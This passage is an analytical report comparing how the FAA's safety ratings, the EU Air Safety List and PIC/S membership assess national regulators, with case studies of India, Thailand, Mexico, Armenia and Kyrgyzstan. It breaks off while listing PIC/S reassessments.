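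Several things may explain why so few authorities fail, even though they must pass all eight elements and ICAO finds many gaps in the average state. Countries with flights to the US probably have stronger authorities than most, the FAA examines fewer areas than ICAO does, and authorities can correct their failings before they get a grade. FAA assessors may also overlook gaps that ICAO's auditors would mark as unsatisfactory.

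The FAA's and ICAO's warnings do not always match either. Ecuador was in Category 1 in April 2025, although ICAO had listed an unresolved Significant Safety Concern there at the end of 2024. Ecuador may have resolved the concern by then, or the concern may have been about something the FAA does not assess, such as air traffic control.

Of the nine countries that the FAA rated unacceptable in 1994, only the Dominican Republic is on the 2025 list, in Category 1. The other eight, including Ghana, Honduras and Uruguay, have no rating. Some may have strong authorities today, but the list doesn't show whether they do. The small number of failures on the list is therefore also not evidence that nearly all the countries that once failed have improved.

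The ratings of Mexico and India, two large aviation markets, could soon change. Mexico still has open findings, and according to Indian press reports, the FAA is scheduled to assess India's authority from 16 to 20 November 2026. Both countries have lost Category 1 before.

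## What happened when India, Thailand and Mexico were downgraded?

India lost Category 1 in January 2014, Thailand in December 2015, and Mexico twice, in July 2010 and May 2021. All three regained it, but Mexico's first downgrade lasted four months and Thailand's lasted more than nine years.

### India, 2012 to 2015

India had held Category 1 since August 1997. In December 2012 ICAO audited its regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), and raised two Significant Safety Concerns (SSCs), one about aircraft operations and one about airworthiness. ICAO confirmed in August 2013 that India had dealt with both, according to The New Indian Express' *US FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight standards from November 16-20* (2026).

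By then the FAA had started its own reassessment. The FAA (2014) dated this from the ICAO audit, but a lawyers' note by Huttler, Mullick and colleagues says the downgrade followed years of consultations, so the FAA may have had doubts earlier. FAA assessors visited in September 2013, a month after ICAO had closed its concerns. India's aviation ministry counted 31 issues they had found, including a need for more and better-trained full-time inspectors, The Express Tribune reported. Live Mint and The Wall Street Journal (2014) put the number at 33. India had corrected the failures that ICAO considered dangerous, but it still had too few people to supervise its airlines.

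India had more than four months to avoid the lower grade. The press reported in mid-November that a downgrade was likely, and the FAA returned in December to check what the DGCA had done. On 20 January 2014 the Indian cabinet approved 75 additional full-time inspectors. The FAA praised the decision but still put India in Category 2 on 31 January. Approved posts still have to be filled, and new inspectors need training before they can judge an airline.

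India's aviation minister, Ajit Singh, called the downgrade disappointing and surprising. The government objected that its ICAO score was well above the global average, according to domain-b's *US to help India get back Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2014). This was a weak defence, because ICAO's score is an average, while the FAA fails an authority for a single weak element.

After India's downgrade, Air India and Jet Airways could keep their American flights but not add any. *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight*, an analysis by the aviation consultancy CAPA, predicted that Jet would suffer most. Jet had a codeshare with United, and Air India was about to join United's airline group, Star Alliance. CAPA's forecast dates from the time of the downgrade and doesn't show how much money or traffic the two airlines lost.

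India regained Category 1 on 8 April 2015, a little over 14 months after losing it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015) reports that India took corrective action but doesn't list the corrections. It also attributes the December 2012 audit to the FAA, which is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the FAA's own account. The new inspector posts are the best-documented change.

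### India's reviews since then

The FAA next examined the DGCA from 25 to 29 October 2021. Final discussions followed in April 2022, and further reviews in July and September. The FAA announced only in April 2023 that India would keep Category 1, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026). During those 18 months, India's published rating was an ordinary pass. ICAO audited India again in November 2022, and India's score rose from 69.95% to 85.65%, according to Aviation World's *FAA ranks Indian Aviation in Category 1*.

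FAA assessors were back in India from 16 to 20 November 2026 to review the usual three areas: licensing, operations and airworthiness. They finished on schedule and briefed senior DGCA officials, but a result was at least a few months away, according to Jagran (2026). India keeps Category 1 while it waits. Air India has the most at stake because it is the only Indian airline with direct flights to the US.

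It is not clear what prompted the visit. Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA's safety oversight system* (2026) describes such assessments as routine, which is plausible five years after the last one. IANS emphasises the fast growth of Indian aviation and a run of accidents, especially the 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad, which killed 260 people. The FAA has used accident reports to choose which countries to visit, so the crash may have affected the timing. The crash alone doesn't show that the DGCA was at fault.

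The DGCA prepared for the visit by auditing IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet. Hindustan Times' *DGCA finds 'serious findings in top airlines' during audit* (2026) reported that the airlines had to respond and might face further action. If the approaching assessment led to these audits, it did some good before the assessors arrived. But a regulator that knows when it will be assessed can also make a special effort, so the assessors may see better oversight than the airlines normally get.

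### Thailand's two warnings

Thailand had been in Category 2 before, from 1996 to 1997. The FAA reassessed it in 2001 and 2008 and left it in Category 1 both times, according to the FAA notice reprinted in AviationPros' *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand*.

ICAO's audit of Thailand in January 2015 produced 572 findings. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) counts 33 of them as SSCs, mainly about how the state certified its airlines. Thailand missed a deadline to correct them, and on 18 June ICAO put a red flag next to the country's name on its public website. CBS News' *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015) reported that Thai officials admitted the industry had grown faster than the regulators could handle.

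The FAA made its own assessment of Thailand in July 2015, held talks until 28 October and announced a downgrade to Category 2 on 1 December. According to 10 Magazine, Thailand's transport minister said the FAA's concerns included inadequate staffing and incomplete vetting of licensed pilots.

The FAA's downgrade had little effect on Thai airlines at first. Thai Airways had flown its last American service, from Bangkok to Los Angeles via Seoul, in late October, so there were no flights left to freeze, according to ch-aviation. In *FAA has downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating to Category 2*, Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015), two analysts at a Thai bank, expected a limited effect on Thai aviation. ICAO's flag did more harm because it led to restrictions on Thai airlines elsewhere.

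Thailand's main reforms were therefore a response to ICAO's warning, and the largest began before the FAA had announced anything. On 1 October 2015 the government broke up its old Department of Civil Aviation, which had both run airports and regulated the industry. The airports went to a separate department, accident investigation went to the transport ministry, and CAAT became an autonomous regulator. CAAT rewrote regulations and recruited and trained technical staff.

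CAAT then made every airline that flew abroad earn its operating certificate again, a process described in its *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017). A subsidiary of Britain's aviation authority supplied experts from April 2016, and recertification began that September. Bangkok Airways received the first new certificate in February 2017. Nine airlines had qualified by 1 September 2017, when any airline without a new certificate had to stop its international flights. ICAO sent a team later that month and lifted the red flag on 6 October.

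Thailand rechecked its airlines and grounded the international services of those that had not passed. This was an unusually direct remedy, because hiring better inspectors does not fix certificates that a regulator has already issued without proper checks.

### Why the FAA waited until 2025

In October 2017, CAAT's director-general expected the FAA to decide in early 2018, according to The Nation's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand*. The decision came in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO removed its red flag.

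ICAO and the FAA used different tests. ICAO's flag concerned an immediate danger, which recertification had largely dealt with. But when ICAO removed the flag, 463 of the 572 findings were still open, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). Thailand's score had risen only from 34.20% to 41.46%, far below the world average. The FAA used an all-or-nothing test, so it had no reason to pass Thailand just because the emergency had ended.

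By 2019 Thailand was much closer to passing. A second ICAO mission raised its score to 65.07%, and in February an FAA team went through the 434 questions on its own checklist and found 26 failures, or 6%. CAAT's *The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand received a Technical Review* (2019) describes this visit as technical assistance, with no effect on the rating. One known failure was a shortage of safety staff. CAAT said it would correct the problems and apply for a formal assessment soon.

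The formal reassessment did not begin until November 2024. The pandemic probably caused part of the delay. Thailand also had little to gain from hurrying, since none of its airlines was flying to the US. The assessors recorded 36 findings, ten more than in 2019. Parts of Thai oversight may have worsened in the meantime, or the formal assessors may have been stricter than the advisers. CAAT's work on the findings included legal changes to protect its independence from political interference, according to The Nation's *Thailand eyes FAA top safety rating after nearly 10 years*.

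From 10 to 12 March 2025, the FAA checked Thailand's corrections. CAAT dates the return to Category 1 to 22 April, although the FAA's list dated 18 April already includes it. ch-aviation reported that no airline was then flying between Thailand and the United States, and that Thai Airways had no immediate plans to resume flights. United began a daily service from Los Angeles to Bangkok via Hong Kong that October, which CAAT (2025) presented as a sign of renewed confidence. The new route is weak evidence that the rating mattered, because Category 2 had never stopped American airlines from flying to Thailand.

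ICAO audited Thailand again in 2025 and gave it a preliminary score of 91.35%, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*. The score leaves out accident investigation, which Thailand's aviation authority doesn't handle. Even so, an authority that had failed about two-thirds of ICAO's questions ten years earlier was now one of the better ones.

### Mexico's short downgrade

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 on 30 July 2010. The main problem was a shortage of inspectors, according to a Reuters report summarised by SmarterTravel. FlightGlobal reported that the regional airline association also blamed a lack of check pilots, the experienced pilots who test whether others are fit to fly. The FAA said Mexico had improved a good deal in recent months but still did not meet all the standards.

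American Airlines and Delta took their codes off flights operated by their Mexican partners. American offered passengers who had booked Mexicana flights under its code a refund or a new ticket issued by Mexicana, according to Business Travel News' *FAA Safety Review Prompts U.S. Carriers To Suspend Mexican Code Shares*. The downgrade's cost to the industry is hard to determine because Mexicana was already going bankrupt and soon stopped flying.

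Mexico regained Category 1 on 1 December, after an FAA review in November. Budd (2010), a travel writer, says in the blog post *FAA rating restored* that the country spent an estimated $50 million and hired 80 inspectors and 40 pilots. He doesn't give a source for these figures, but they fit the reported problem, a shortage of staff, which a government can fix quickly if it is willing to pay. Unger, in *FAA Restores Mexico's Air Safety Rating*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as calling such a fast recovery unusual.

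### Mexico's long downgrade

The FAA downgraded Mexico again even after the country had replaced its aviation directorate with a new regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC). The FAA reassessed AFAC between October 2020 and February 2021, found several failures to meet ICAO standards and lowered Mexico's rating on 25 May 2021, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Press reports put the number of deficiencies at 28.

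Delta had to remove its code from Aeromexico's flights, but Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's flights (AIN, *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2*, 2021). The FAA itself supervises Delta's flights, so Mexico's rating does not affect them.

The freeze on new services hurt Mexican airlines more, because it came just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. About 17.4 million passengers flew between the two countries in the first half of 2022, 8% more than in the same period of 2019, according to Airgways' *EEUU domina mercado de México* (2022). American Airlines had 21% of the traffic, up from 12% in 2019. Argus calculated that the three main Mexican airlines' share fell from 32% before the downgrade to around 27% in the first half of 2023. At 2022 traffic levels, that five-point drop equals roughly 870,000 passengers every six months.

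Individual airlines had to change their plans. Viva Aerobus suspended the launch of seven routes and Volaris postponed one to Los Angeles, according to AirInsight. Aeromexico had received 40 new aircraft but could not use them on American routes, so it flew older, more expensive ones there. The rule is meant to limit passengers' exposure to poorly supervised flights, but it also kept older aircraft on those routes.

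Estimates of the total loss vary. A study for Mexico's tourism business council, reported by Aviación al Día (2022), put it at $460 million and 2.3 million passengers by mid-2022. A year later, the head of the airlines' trade association told Skift (2023) that the cost exceeded a billion dollars. Both organisations represent businesses that wanted the government to act, and any estimate depends on guessing how fast the airlines would have grown otherwise. The shift in market share is better evidence, although the pandemic affected that too.

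### Slow repairs

The Mexican government first promised to recover the rating within four months. In June 2022, 13 months after the downgrade, the FAA did another technical review at AFAC's request. An unnamed official told the newspaper Milenio that Mexico had fixed the 28 original problems but that the FAA had found more than 20 new ones, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. The transport ministry confirmed that the FAA had raised concerns about aviation law, the budget, hiring suitable staff and inspection systems.

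These problems were harder to fix than the shortage of 2010 because AFAC could not pass a law or increase its own budget. Rogelio Rodríguez, a former executive of AFAC's predecessor, complained in the spring of 2022 that the government had provided no extra money to address the FAA's concerns. He also said that AFAC could not prove its inspectors had completed adequate training. President López Obrador denied that problems were going unaddressed and suggested that business interests were behind the criticism.

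The FAA helped Mexico under technical assistance agreements and sent experts several times. Mexico's Congress amended the civil aviation law in the spring of 2023, and the FAA restored the country's Category 1 rating on 14 September (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

The airlines expanded as soon as they could. Mexico's transport minister said they would open at least 55 new routes by the end of the year, with about 500 extra flights a week, according to Mexico News Daily's *3 things you need to know about new Mexico-US flights*. AirlineGeeks' *A Synopsis* calculated that the airlines' capacity on American routes, which had been roughly flat in 2021, would be 16% higher at the end of 2023 than two years before. So the freeze had left demand unmet, though some of the increase was recovery from the pandemic.

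Mexican airlines had 40% of the capacity between Mexico and the United States in the summer of 2026, up from 34% two years earlier. OAG's *One Million Seats Gone* attributes the increase mainly to deliveries of new aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation has also withdrawn permission for several Mexican services in a separate dispute over the treatment of American airlines. We therefore can't learn much about the value of the rating from the later figures.

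### Did the downgrades make governments reform?

The threat of a downgrade seems to have influenced governments at least as much as the downgrade itself. India's cabinet approved the new inspectors while the FAA was still deciding. Thailand, under pressure after ICAO flagged it, created its new regulator two months before the FAA's announcement. We can't tell how often such threats succeed, because a country that corrects its failings in time never appears among the downgrades. The FAA's early assessments, made before it published any ratings, suggest that such corrections are fairly common.

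Thailand is the best evidence that regulators respond faster when a bad grade does more harm to their airlines' business. Its aviation authority faced warnings from both ICAO and the FAA in the same year. It cleared the ICAO warning, which restricted its airlines' existing business, in 28 months, but took more than nine years to clear the FAA warning, which affected a market they had just left. The FAA was also asking for more than ICAO, however, so Thailand might have needed longer to satisfy it even if its airlines had been running many flights to the United States.

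Mexico fits this pattern less well. Its airlines depended heavily on the American market in both 2010 and 2021, but the second recovery took seven times as long as the first. One reason is that the later problems involved legislation and budgets as well as staff. Another is that a downgrade first hurts the airlines, which can't fix the regulator themselves. They can only lobby the ministers who control its funding, and in Mexico that took over two years.

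Countries that earned or regained the rating could still lose it later. Mexico lost it again ten and a half years after its first recovery, and in October 2026 it once more had open findings. Thailand first earned Category 1 in 1997 and lost it 18 years later. A government that hires inspectors to pass an assessment has to keep paying and training them after the pressure has gone.

All three countries also have large tourist industries and enough money to rebuild an aviation authority when they decide to. A poorer country with one small airline might respond differently. The restored ratings show that the FAA was satisfied with the regulators, but not whether passengers were safer afterwards. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that testing this would take accident data from far more than three countries.

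### How long it took

The table counts time from the first deficiency an outside assessor is known to have found. It gives a range where only the month of an audit is known, and it rounds the time to restoration to the nearest month.

| Case | First known deficiency | Downgrade to Category 2 | Return to Category 1 | Months from deficiency to downgrade | Months from downgrade to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
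| India | December 2012 (ICAO audit) | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | 13–14 | 14 |
| Thailand | January 2015 (ICAO audit) | 1 December 2015 | 22 April 2025 | 10–11 | 113 |
| Mexico, first downgrade | Unknown | 30 July 2010 | 1 December 2010 | Unknown | 4 |
| Mexico, second downgrade | Between October 2020 and February 2021 (FAA reassessment) | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | 3–8 | 28 |

ICAO acted faster on Thailand than the FAA did, publishing its flag about five months after the audit. The FAA visited India nine months after ICAO's audit there and Thailand six months after, so much of the delay passed before the FAA's formal procedure had really begun.

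The detection lags were longer than these intervals, because each regulator had been weakening before any outsider recorded it. The FAA had last checked Thailand in 2008, and the decline could have started at any time in the next seven years. If Thai officials were right that the industry outgrew its regulators, oversight fell further behind each year as airlines added aircraft, rather than failing at a single moment. Until the day of each downgrade, the rating placed no limit on the new US flights that the country's airlines could start.

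## How does the EU Air Safety List ban airlines for their regulator's failings?

If the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a country cannot supervise its airlines properly, it can ban all of them from European airspace. This is stricter than an FAA downgrade, after which a country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States.

Before 2006 each member state decided for itself which foreign airlines to ban, so an airline banned by one could still fly to another. The Commission later explained that the EU needed common rules because countries were enforcing international safety standards too weakly, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) created a single list that every member state must enforce. The Commission adopted the first version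 in March 2006, starting from the bans member states had reported.

### What counts as evidence

The regulation sets out "common criteria" for a ban, some of which concern the airline. European inspectors may keep finding serious faults on its parked aircraft, or an accident may point to deeper problems in how it operates. The Commission also considers whether the airline answers questions promptly and has a credible plan to correct its faults.

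Other criteria are whether the regulator refuses to cooperate when European officials raise concerns and whether it can enforce ICAO's standards. To judge enforcement, the Commission looks at ICAO's audits and at whether other countries have turned away airlines that the regulator supervises. It also checks whether the regulator has certified airlines that are really based elsewhere, which are hard to supervise because their managers and mechanics work in another country.

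An ICAO audit doesn't ban any airline by itself, but it can help to justify a ban in Europe. No particular score triggers a ban, because the Commission decides each case on its merits. This lets it weigh different kinds of evidence but makes its decisions harder to predict.

### From a concern to a ban

The European Commission takes its proposals to the EU Air Safety Committee, a group of aviation experts from the member states. The Commission says the committee normally meets two or three times a year. By law, the Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs changing, and any member state can ask for a change.

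Before imposing a ban, the Commission tells the airline the main facts against it. The airline can read the documents, reply in writing and speak to the committee. The regulation guarantees this hearing only to airlines, but the committee hears regulators too.

Armenia's regulator had such a hearing in November 2025. The Commission had banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020, and European experts who visited in September 2025 recorded 58 problems. The regulator told the committee it had solved 31 of them and the rest were procedural. The committee could not confirm this because the regulator had judged for itself that the problems were solved. Under questioning, the regulator's officials admitted that several might need another look.

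The visiting experts had found completed checklists for requirements that nobody had really checked. Inspectors had also used a checklist meant for aeroplanes to certify a helicopter company. Armenia proposed lifting the ban and monitoring its airlines for a fixed period, but the European Commission refused, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025).

In an emergency, a member state can immediately ban an airline from its own territory. It must then inform the Commission and ask for an EU-wide decision. If national measures don't resolve a serious risk, the Commission can impose a provisional ban across the EU, which it must bring to the committee within 10 working days. The committee only advises on a provisional ban, whereas a large enough majority of member states can block an ordinary update.

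The ordinary procedure can also be quick. European experts finished a visit to Kyrgyzstan on 15 September 2006, and the Commission banned the country's airlines less than four weeks later, on 12 October. The FAA took about seven months after its visit to downgrade Malaysia. As with ICAO's deadlines, though, the four weeks exclude the time when Kyrgyz oversight was weak and nobody from Europe had checked it.

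The Commission does not always impose a ban when it finds problems. In the same month, it left the Ghanaian airline Johnsons Air off the list despite known deficiencies. The airline had produced a plan to correct them, and Ghana's authorities had to explain how they would supervise its flights abroad. The Commission planned to review the case within three months.

### One airline, a whole country or certain aircraft

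The 48th update of the list, in June 2026, left 154 airlines banned and two restricted to certain aircraft. The European Commission groups them as follows:

| Scope | Airlines | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Every airline certified in a country | 126 | Airlines from 12 African countries (Angola, with two exceptions, Congo (Brazzaville), Djibouti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Libya, Liberia, Sierra Leone, São Tomé and Príncipe, Tanzania and Sudan) and from Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname |
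| Named Russian airlines | 22 | Aeroflot, Pobeda, Ural Airlines and 19 others |
| Other named airlines | 6 | Air Express Algeria, Air Zimbabwe, Avior Airlines (Venezuela), Fly Baghdad (Iraq), Iran Aseman Airlines and Iraqi Airways |
| Restricted to certain aircraft | 2 | Iran Air and Air Koryo (North Korea) |

This still appears to be the current list in early December 2026, although the Commission published a December update in both 2024 and 2025.

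A ban on one airline does not affect others from the same country. Euronews (2026) counted Air Express Algeria among the 126, but the Commission banned it for its own failings and did not ban Algeria's other airlines.

A country-wide ban covers every airline that the regulator certifies, including airlines unknown to the Commission. The December 2025 version of the list names no airlines for Liberia or Sierra Leone. For Tanzania it names 34 operators, including hot-air balloon companies and a skydiving business.

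The total number of banned airlines is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. It rose from 129 in December 2024 to 169 by September 2025 (*Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). Most of the increase came from Tanzania, which has many small operators.

Partial restrictions are useful when the Commission trusts some of an airline's aircraft but not others. Iran Air may not fly its Fokker 100s or Boeing 747s to Europe, and Air Koryo may fly only two Tupolev Tu-204s there. In 2006 the Commission cleared one Air Service Comores aircraft, a small Let 410, because the Comorian authorities had supplied enough information about its safety.

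### What a ban stops

A banned airline has to end its flights to the EU and may not cross European airspace on the way to somewhere else. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has an alert system that detects banned airlines. The Commission can also list an airline that has never flown to Europe, which keeps it from starting.

The FAA relies on extra inspections to protect passengers on the flights that continue. A European ban protects passengers by stopping the airline's flights, but European inspectors then seldom see its aircraft, so later evidence of improvement has to come mainly from documents and visits.

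Like the FAA, the EU lets a banned airline use aircraft hired, with their crews, from an airline that is not banned. The aircraft may carry the banned airline's colours, so passengers can't tell from the paint which airline is responsible for the flight.

Passengers whose journey starts in the EU also have some protection on flights elsewhere. The seller must tell them which airline will operate each flight. If the Commission then bans that airline, the seller must offer a refund or another route, even for a connecting flight entirely outside the EU.

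### A permit before the first flight

Besides the Air Safety List, which bans airlines when there is evidence against them, Europe has a second scheme that requires evidence in their favour before they start flying there. Any foreign airline that wants to make commercial flights to the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland needs a third-country operator (TCO) authorisation from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Without one, it cannot get operating permits from individual countries.

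The airline submits its home certificate, answers questionnaires and uploads operating documents. If EASA is satisfied with these, it finishes the assessment within 30 days of receiving everything it needs. If EASA has doubts, it may call the airline to a meeting in Cologne or audit the airline at its base. This can take several months, because EASA issues the authorisation only after the airline has corrected any failings.

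EASA examines an airline more closely when it has little reliable information about the airline or its home country. So EASA practises reliance rather than recognition. It also keeps monitoring the airlines it authorises and can suspend their authorisations, as it did with Pakistan's national airline in 2020.

Refusal of a TCO authorisation can lead to a ban, because the common criteria include EASA's rejection of an application on safety grounds. In December 2024, EASA's concerns about Air Tanzania led to both a refusal and a listing, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU*. The refusal alone would have kept the airline from landing in the EU. The listing also barred it from flying over Europe without landing, which requires no TCO authorisation, and warned the public.

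A year later, the ban covered every airline certified in Tanzania. Examining one airline may have led European officials to doubt its regulator, though they may also have had other evidence.

A banned airline can still apply to EASA for an authorisation, but EASA must audit it on site and can't issue the authorisation until the Commission lifts the ban. If the ban is due to the failings of the airline's regulator, EASA must also consult the Commission before processing the application.

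### Why Russian airlines are on the list

The European Commission (2022) listed 22 Russian airlines, citing "serious safety deficiencies". The deficiencies arose from the sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of foreign-registered aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. When the leasing companies tried to take them back, Russia put many of them on its own register and let the airlines keep flying them without valid certificates of airworthiness.

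Under the Chicago Convention, those certificates must come from the state of registration, and an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. The foreign authorities responsible for the aircraft could no longer check them, and Russia's regulator had allowed the airlines to ignore the rules, though the aircraft themselves had not suddenly become unsafe.

The Commission blamed specific airlines as well as their regulator, and it lists the 22 airlines by name instead of banning every airline certified in Russia. The listing stopped few flights, if any, at the time, because sanctions had already closed EU airspace to Russian airlines. It would matter much more if the EU lifted the sanctions before the airlines corrected the problem.

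### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the list

Two Kyrgyz airlines, Phoenix Aviation and Reem Air, were already on the list in 2006 when the European Commission considered the whole country, according to RFE/RL's *European Commission Bans Two More Central Asian Airlines* (2006). The experts who visited that September concluded that the aviation authority could not enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they visited held Kyrgyz certificates but did their main business from other countries, according to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1543/2006* (2006).

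The ban lasted 19 years and eight months. Serious work to end it seems to have begun only after Kyrgyzstan and the Commission renewed contact in 2023. EASA gave technical help, and by October 2025 the Kyrgyz authority reported that it had doubled its staff for air operations, licensing and airworthiness. The Kyrgyz parliament had also adopted a new aviation law.

The Commission would not send assessors until the law applied and the authority had recertified every airline under it. It also wanted the number of airlines to match the authority's capacity to supervise them. The Times of Central Asia reports that the authority reassessed all its airlines between December 2025 and February 2026, and that the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight. ch-aviation (2026) puts the final number at seven. Thailand had used the same remedy to satisfy ICAO.

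European assessors visited Kyrgyzstan in March 2026 and made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. By the committee's meeting in May, Kyrgyzstan had dealt with 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. The Commission lifted the ban in June, even though some staff training and document control were still inconsistent. The FAA, by contrast, requires a country to correct all its failings before returning to Category 1. Kyrgyzstan has to report to the Commission before each committee meeting, and member states are to prioritise inspecting its airlines' aircraft.

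The airlines also need TCO authorisations. The state-owned Asman Airlines hopes to fly to Germany after two Airbus A321s arrive in March 2027. Officials had agreed to buy the aircraft before the Commission lifted the ban, so the prospect of European business may have encouraged the reforms. Kyrgyz governments perhaps had less reason to reform quickly for most of the previous two decades.

### Is it fair to ban a sound airline?

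A country-wide ban can punish airlines that have done nothing wrong. An airline can't hire inspectors for its government or rewrite the aviation law, yet it may lose its European business for years until ministers act. During a 2025 visit to Armenia, European experts found the maintenance at Armenia Airways and Shirak Avia satisfactory, but both airlines remained banned.

The European Commission in effect treats an airline's certificate as only as reliable as the authority that issued it. In 2006 the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that it had certified eight new airlines. The Commission put all eight on the list without citing any fault of their own, because the Congolese authorities could not supervise them. It also removed African International Airways from the list after the airline exchanged its certificate from Swaziland (now Eswatini) for one from South Africa, whose regulator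 the Commission trusted more.

The Armenian airlines were not clearly sound either. Shirak Avia had miscalculated its reserve fuel, and Armenia Airways had not given its crews all their conversion training. A competent regulator should catch such mistakes. In Kyrgyzstan, well over half of the airlines lost their certificates once the authority reassessed them. This suggests that the old certificates were poor evidence of safety, though some of those airlines may hardly have been flying, and the authority was under pressure to reduce the number of airlines.

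But evidence can also come from outside the home regulator. EASA can audit an airline directly, and the Commission can exempt an airline from a country-wide ban. The Commission banned all Angolan airlines in 2008, but let the national airline, TAAG, return to Europe under restrictions in 2009 and removed those restrictions in 2019.

TAAG's later record shows the difficulty with such exceptions. An EASA audit in April 2025 found serious problems at the airline and incomplete supervision by Angola's regulator. EASA began the process of suspending TAAG's authorisation, then stopped in June after accepting the airline's corrective plan. An exempted airline still needs ongoing supervision, and if its own regulator can't provide it, foreign inspectors have to do more of the work. EASA can manage this for one or two airlines in a country. Doing the same for all 34 listed Tanzanian operators would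 be a poor use of inspectors, since many of them run safari flights or balloon trips and will probably never fly to Europe.

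## How do medicines regulators reassess and list one another?

Many medicines regulators use each other's factory inspections instead of sending their own inspectors abroad. Members of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which are the parts of medicines regulators that inspect factories, assess one another. WHO evaluates regulators from outside and looks at more of their work, including oversight of clinical trials and monitoring of side effects.

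### What a manufacturing inspection is

An inspector visits a factory to check that it follows good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines consistently and without contamination. Laboratories can test only a sample of the tablets in a batch, so regulators also need to know how the factory made the batch. In its audit checklist, PIC/S (2022) expects each country's rules to cover premises, equipment, staff, hygiene, the testing of raw materials and finished products, records, complaints and recalls, among other things. Inspectors examine the critical stages of production, rank the faults they find by risk and decide whether the factory complies overall.

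One factory may supply dozens of countries, and without cooperation each might send its own inspectors. PIC/S wants a single inspection per site to satisfy every regulator, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The scheme began in 1995 as an extension of a 1970 treaty under which countries recognised each other's inspections, but it is looser than the treaty. Under the rules in PIC/S's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), members don't have to share their inspection reports or accept another member's conclusions, so they practise reliance rather than recognition.

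A PIC/S survey found that some members do not trust other members' inspection reports, according to the article *PIC/S publishes Annual Report for 2022*. PIC/S then asked members what stopped them from relying on each other's inspections. The main barrier in the 35 replies was national law, though members also mentioned language, missing information and the format of certificates. A good grade is of little use to an authority whose own law requires it to inspect the factory anyway.

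### How an inspectorate joins

An applicant describes its laws, staff and procedures in a questionnaire and assesses itself against the 78 indicators in the audit checklist. PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) set that year's application fee at 24,000 Swiss francs. Experts from member authorities review the documents, then visit the applicant and watch its inspectors carry out at least two factory inspections.

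Watching real inspections is a much better test of a regulator than reading its documents. An auditor who accompanies an inspector around a factory has a good chance of noticing checklists filled in without the checks being done, as happened at Armenia's aviation authority.

The auditors report what needs correcting, and PIC/S can send them back to verify the corrections. Every existing member must then agree to admit the applicant. An application usually takes three to six years, according to PIC/S's *Compliance*, and PIC/S should normally reject one that takes longer than six. Jordan submitted a complete application in January 2021 and became the 57th member on 1 January 2026, as PIC/S announced.

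Some applications to PIC/S stall. PIC/S froze Russia's in 2022 because the war in Ukraine prevented a visit. An Armenian agency that had applied in 2017 learned in 2023 that it should work on a new application with the other Armenian bodies that share its responsibilities. PIC/S wants to assess every body involved in a country's inspections, because good inspections achieve little if the agency responsible for enforcement doesn't act.

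### How auditors weigh what they find

The checklist groups its indicators under headings and ranks most of them by importance. The table gives examples.

| Rank | What auditors check |
|---|---|
| Critical | Legal powers to enter factories and seize products, procedures for inspections, action against factories that break the rules, access to laboratories |
| Very important | The number, qualifications and training of inspectors, and rules on conflicts of interest |
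| Important | Storage of inspection data, appeals, and standards for sending alerts |

The staffing indicator is in the second rank. It requires enough inspectors to carry out the authority's inspection programme, so an authority that lost staff could in theory still pass by planning fewer inspections. Auditors also look at how the authority plans inspections, which should make this harder.

The EU audits its own inspectorates with the same basic checklist. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2020), auditors state whether the inspectorate fulfils each indicator and whether it complies overall. A serious failing therefore gets its own entry in the report, whereas it could go unnoticed in ICAO's overall percentage.

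Outsiders seldom see these reports. The EU programme shares results outside the European Economic Area only if the country concerned asks it to. PIC/S's annual report names the members under reassessment but leaves out the auditors' findings. To the public, membership is a pass-or-fail grade, like the FAA's categories.

### How members are reassessed

For many years PIC/S assessed only applicants, and nobody had assessed its founding members. In 2000 it began to reassess all members. Its rules require this "on a regular basis" and let it accept audits from equivalent programmes, including the EU's.

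The EU programme aims to audit each of its 44 inspectorates every five years, which would require eight or nine audits a year. The Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network that set up the programme, gives five to six years as the typical interval. HMA reports three audits in 2022 and eleven in 2023, with fifteen planned for 2024 and nine for 2025. The pandemic probably explains the low number in 2022 and the later increase.

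PIC/S's own reassessments have often run late. It had six under way in 2023:

- **Taiwan** had its visit in late October and early November.
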